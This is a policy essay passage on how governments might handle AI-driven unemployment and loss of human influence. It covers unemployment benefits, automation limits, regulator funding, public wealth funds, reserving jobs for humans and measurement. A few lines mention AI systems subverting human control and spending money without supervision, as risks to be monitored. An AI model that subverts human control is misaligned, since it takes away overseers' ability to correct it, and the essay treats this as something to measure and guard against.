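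Unemployment benefits support people who have not found a job. Anthropic cites research finding that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the 2008 recession and the pandemic. But only about one in four unemployed Americans receives benefits, according to *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. During the pandemic, states with old computer systems took months to start emergency payments and paid out billions of dollars improperly. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from a workers' rights group, criticises Congress for responding with a patchwork of new programmes instead of reforming the old system.

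In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the maximum length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. An automatic rule like this could also help with the third link in the chain, because Congress wouldn't need to vote on raising benefits during a crisis and would have more time for other laws, including laws on AI safety.

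Governments could also slow the spread of AI through workplaces. Anthropic says it would support rules on how fast AI displaces workers if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every firm, since a firm that held back alone would lose business to its rivals. A milder option is a tax credit for companies that move staff into new roles instead of laying them off. Job subsidies have preserved employment in past downturns, but they have also kept unproductive firms going and attracted fraud.

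Another bill described by CBS News would tax AI companies on the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that people use, at a rate that rises with unemployment. The tax would slow automation most during a shock. Nobody has tried such a tax on AI, and it would restrain the use of AI more than research, because a company can train a dangerous model before it has any customers.

### Limiting the political damage

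Compensation can soften the political reaction to job losses if it reaches the people who lost their jobs. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost votes in 2004 because of layoffs caused by trade, but he lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. Regions exposed to Chinese imports did polarise despite receiving more government money, but most of that extra money came through disability, retirement and health programmes, and very little through the scheme for workers who had lost jobs to trade.

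In 2020, before most of its coal mines had closed, Germany promised its mining regions up to €40 billion in compensation by 2038. The radical-right party AfD has still done very well in one of those regions, Lusatia. But the party is strong throughout eastern Germany, so its success in Lusatia doesn't show that the money had no effect.

Help targeted at particular places would suit a town that loses a large call centre. Hyman and colleagues think this approach may work, because wage insurance got people back to work sooner without making them more or less likely to move. But it is poorly suited to the current job losses, because the young people whom firms are not hiring live all over the country. Help targeted by age or occupation would reach more of them.

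Giving residents a real say over local AI projects might also reduce anger. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) argues that governments can make violence less likely by responding to legitimate complaints. She points to 14 states that are considering pauses in data-centre construction while they study its effects. She also cites polls in which only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use it. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving residents a vote on a data centre raises either figure.

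A local vote on a data center would probably help only if residents saw the plans for water and electricity in advance and could refuse. Consulting them after the council had signed the contract might increase distrust. Even a veto over the data center would not give residents control over layoffs that the models running there may cause. Giving workers a say within their firms would be more relevant to jobs. In Germany, for example, elected works councils can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense when a firm introduces AI.

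### Protecting the regulator

Funding an AI regulator through fees on AI companies would remove the financial reason to cut it in a crisis, but a regulator can become too dependent on the companies that fund it. Before 2008, savings banks paid for the US Office of Thrift Supervision, and more than a tenth of its revenue came from the largest, Washington Mutual. Banks could also leave its supervision by changing their type of licence. The office was lenient with Washington Mutual, which collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

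AI regulators would have the same problem, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Compulsory fees, set by a formula that neither the regulator nor the companies could renegotiate, would reduce it. The regulator would also need savings. If fees were a fixed share of the industry's revenue and a crash halved that revenue, the regulator's budget would halve just when companies were most tempted to skip safety work. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for two years.

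Multi-year funding can add some protection. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration under laws that Congress renews every five years. The agency can collect the fees only if Congress maintains its own contribution, so politicians can't simply use the fees to replace public money. In return, the companies got faster decisions, under deadlines that critics think have led the agency to rush some approvals.

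No funding rule can protect a regulator from a government that wants to weaken it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, not through a yearly vote in Congress. But in 2025 its acting director declined to request more money and tried to fire most of the staff, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half.

Limits on the industry's political spending would reduce pressure on the politicians who control regulators. But the US Supreme Court has treated independent campaign spending as protected speech since 1976, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it extended that protection to companies and unions, so a cap on super PACs would need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment. Congress could still require faster disclosure of donors or offer candidates public money. A cap would also have restrained Public First, the network that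 wanted stricter oversight and outspent its main rival in 2026. It would not affect lobbying, on which some of the largest technology companies spent $50 million in nine months before the midterms, according to Abrams.

### Giving people a share of AI companies

Policies that protect the regulator do little about the direct route, in which people lose economic leverage because nobody needs their work. One response is Anthropic's proposal to make people owners by giving every American an investment account, which could include shares in AI companies. The federal government has already started accounts for newborns. Such accounts grow slowly. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 after 18 years. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

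A public wealth fund could be much larger. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would give the federal government half the shares of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. He estimates that the fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). That is $340 billion a year for roughly 340 million Americans. The bill would let the government spend 5 percent of the fund's value annually, so the shares would have to be worth about $6.8 trillion to support those payments. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders accepts that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. A congressional report also warned that the plan could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake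 in AI companies* (2026).

Under Sam Altman's smaller plan, six companies, including OpenAI, would give the government 5 percent of their shares, worth about $800 billion, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. They object that the government would gradually use up the fund, and they prefer a permanent one like Norway's. A permanent fund of $800 billion that paid out 4 percent a year would give each American less than $100 a year.

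Public ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate lightly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth. Senator Angus King called this a "built-in conflict of interest" in Semafor's *Debatable*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may see a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

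The US government is already taking stakes in companies in other industries. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts deals with 41 companies, though 22 of them had only been announced. A Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon's investments has acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption".

Sanders wants voting shares so that the public could block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. But the president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, with the Senate's approval. Citizens would have power over AI companies only through the government, which Kulveit and colleagues fear may stop serving them. If citizens elected the board, their power would not depend on the president's goodwill.

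### Why a basic income supplies money without bargaining power

People have bargaining power if they can withhold something the other side needs. Someone who lives on a state payment has no labour to withhold, and the state can stop the payment. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this gives the state leverage over its citizens.

Alaska shows how easily a government can reduce such a payment, even in a democracy where almost everyone receives it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the annual budget.

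Trials of basic income have not tested this problem. In one large American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The result helps to estimate the cost of a basic income, but not its effects in a society where most people have no other income.

As long as employers still need workers, a basic income can increase workers' power, because people who can pay the rent can afford to strike or quit. *Solidarity Insurance*, a paper from the economic research institute PERI at the University of Massachusetts, proposes a narrower version that would pay unemployment benefits to strikers and to people who quit because AI or something else has made their working conditions much worse.

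Workers could use that power to secure rights while employers still need them. A constitutional right to a share of national income, with payments that rise automatically, would be harder to remove than a yearly budget item. Individual ownership of assets would be even safer if courts protected property. Both work only if someone can enforce the law against the government, so citizens would also need to hold some jobs the government could not function without.

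Whittlestone suggests keeping humans in certain parts of politics, the economy and infrastructure. The most valuable jobs to reserve for humans would be those that let them stop something dangerous, such as the jobs of soldiers, police officers, judges and the engineers who can cut power to a data centre. Rotating some of these jobs among ordinary citizens, as courts do with jurors, would keep that power from being concentrated among a few people.

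Reserving jobs for humans protects nobody if the people in them only approve what an AI recommends. They need time to examine each decision, enough practice to judge it, and protection from being fired if they refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also propose restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries could gain by evading them. But international agreement is possible where the danger is obvious. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

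### What could governments measure?

Governments need to know whether people are losing influence before it is too late to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, some of which are much easier to measure than others:

| Indicator | Could anyone measure it now? |
|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Yes, though figures arrive late |
| Complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them | Roughly, from their length and wording, but laws were complicated before AI |
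| AI's share of GDP | Only in part, from AI companies' sales |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | No, firms would have to record and report them |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | No, payment companies would have to label the transactions |

AI's share of the economy is hard even to define. If a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract and pays $20 for the AI that does nine-tenths of the drafting, AI's share is 2 percent measured by cost and 90 percent measured by work. If competition made AI cheaper, its share by cost could fall even as people did less of the work.

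*The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on AI investment, robots, the electricity computing uses, and firms' use of AI. These show how fast AI is spreading, but not whether people still make the important decisions.

AI companies could report on themselves too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how much research spending goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert human control. These measures would be especially useful because they cover the workplaces where people most need to stay in control.

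A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would make large companies report every quarter how many workers they dismissed or hired, and how many posts they left empty, because of AI. The empty posts matter most now, since firms are mainly cutting back on hiring. But each company would decide for itself what counted as an effect of AI, according to Fox News' *AI could drive US unemployment to 20%, senators warn*. The bill has support from both parties but has stalled in Congress, according to World Journal's summary of a New York Times report.

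Kasirzadeh proposes a network of monitors, each responsible for one sector or system, that would share data much as financial regulators do to spot risks that spread between banks. For example, an employment agency might see more people out of work for over a year while a cybersecurity agency sees more attacks on power grids, and neither trend might look alarming until someone saw them together. Separate, central bodies would oversee the most advanced AI.

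Governments could start such a network now with existing agencies, but nobody knows which combination of readings should trigger action. Anthropic suggests using unemployment as the main trigger for economic support, alongside wages and the number of people in the labour force. Unemployment alone would be misleading, since the American rate fell in 2026 partly because people left the labour force. Anthropic also wants a small government unit to test in advance how institutions would cope with a shock. Its tests could cover the AI regulator, for instance by asking how many model inspections the regulator could still carry out after losing a fifth of its staff.

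### Where the policies conflict

Slower automation could reduce the growth that pays for welfare. If national income is 100 today, after ten years it will be about 148 with 4 percent annual growth and 122 with 2 percent. A government that takes 30 percent of it in tax would then collect about 44 with fast growth and 37 with slow growth. But fast automation may also shift income from wages to profits, which most governments tax more lightly. If that cut the government's share to 25 percent, fast growth would also bring in only 37. Slowing automation therefore takes much less revenue from welfare if the government cannot tax the gains from faster growth.

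Taxing those gains can make the government more dependent on AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, for example, would take 50 percent of the AI industry's excess profits for a fund that could pay for retraining. Retraining programmes would then depend on the industry staying very profitable. Taxes on consumption or land would spread the risk. A wealth fund could also spread it by selling AI shares and buying others, much as Norway invests its oil money abroad. Sanders's bill forbids such sales. The ban would preserve the public's shareholder votes in AI companies but leave the fund dependent on those companies.

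Policies designed for a temporary shock could also do harm if the job losses are permanent. Anthropic warns that some of its own short-term proposals could make matters worse by tying income more closely to employment, when a society without enough jobs would need to loosen that tie. Wage insurance and subsidies for keeping staff both have this drawback, so governments would need to set end dates for them or review them as conditions changed.

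### Policies worth having anyway

Some of these policies would be worthwhile even if job losses had no effect on existential risk. Reliable unemployment benefits help in every recession, and wage insurance seems to pay for itself on a small scale. Better statistics on AI and jobs would be cheap and would help settle the dispute over why firms are hiring fewer beginners. A well-funded AI regulator could also prevent hacking and fraud, which already do harm.

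Universal investment accounts are harder to judge, because a government could also reduce inequality through ordinary taxes and benefits. Existential risk is a further reason to prefer accounts, since people who own assets may keep more power than people who receive payments.

The case for reserving jobs for humans depends heavily on the danger of losing control. If AI could do a job better and nobody's power were at stake, keeping a person in it would mean worse service or higher prices. Slowing automation across the economy has similar drawbacks, although a short delay might be justified to spare workers a sudden collapse in demand for their skills.
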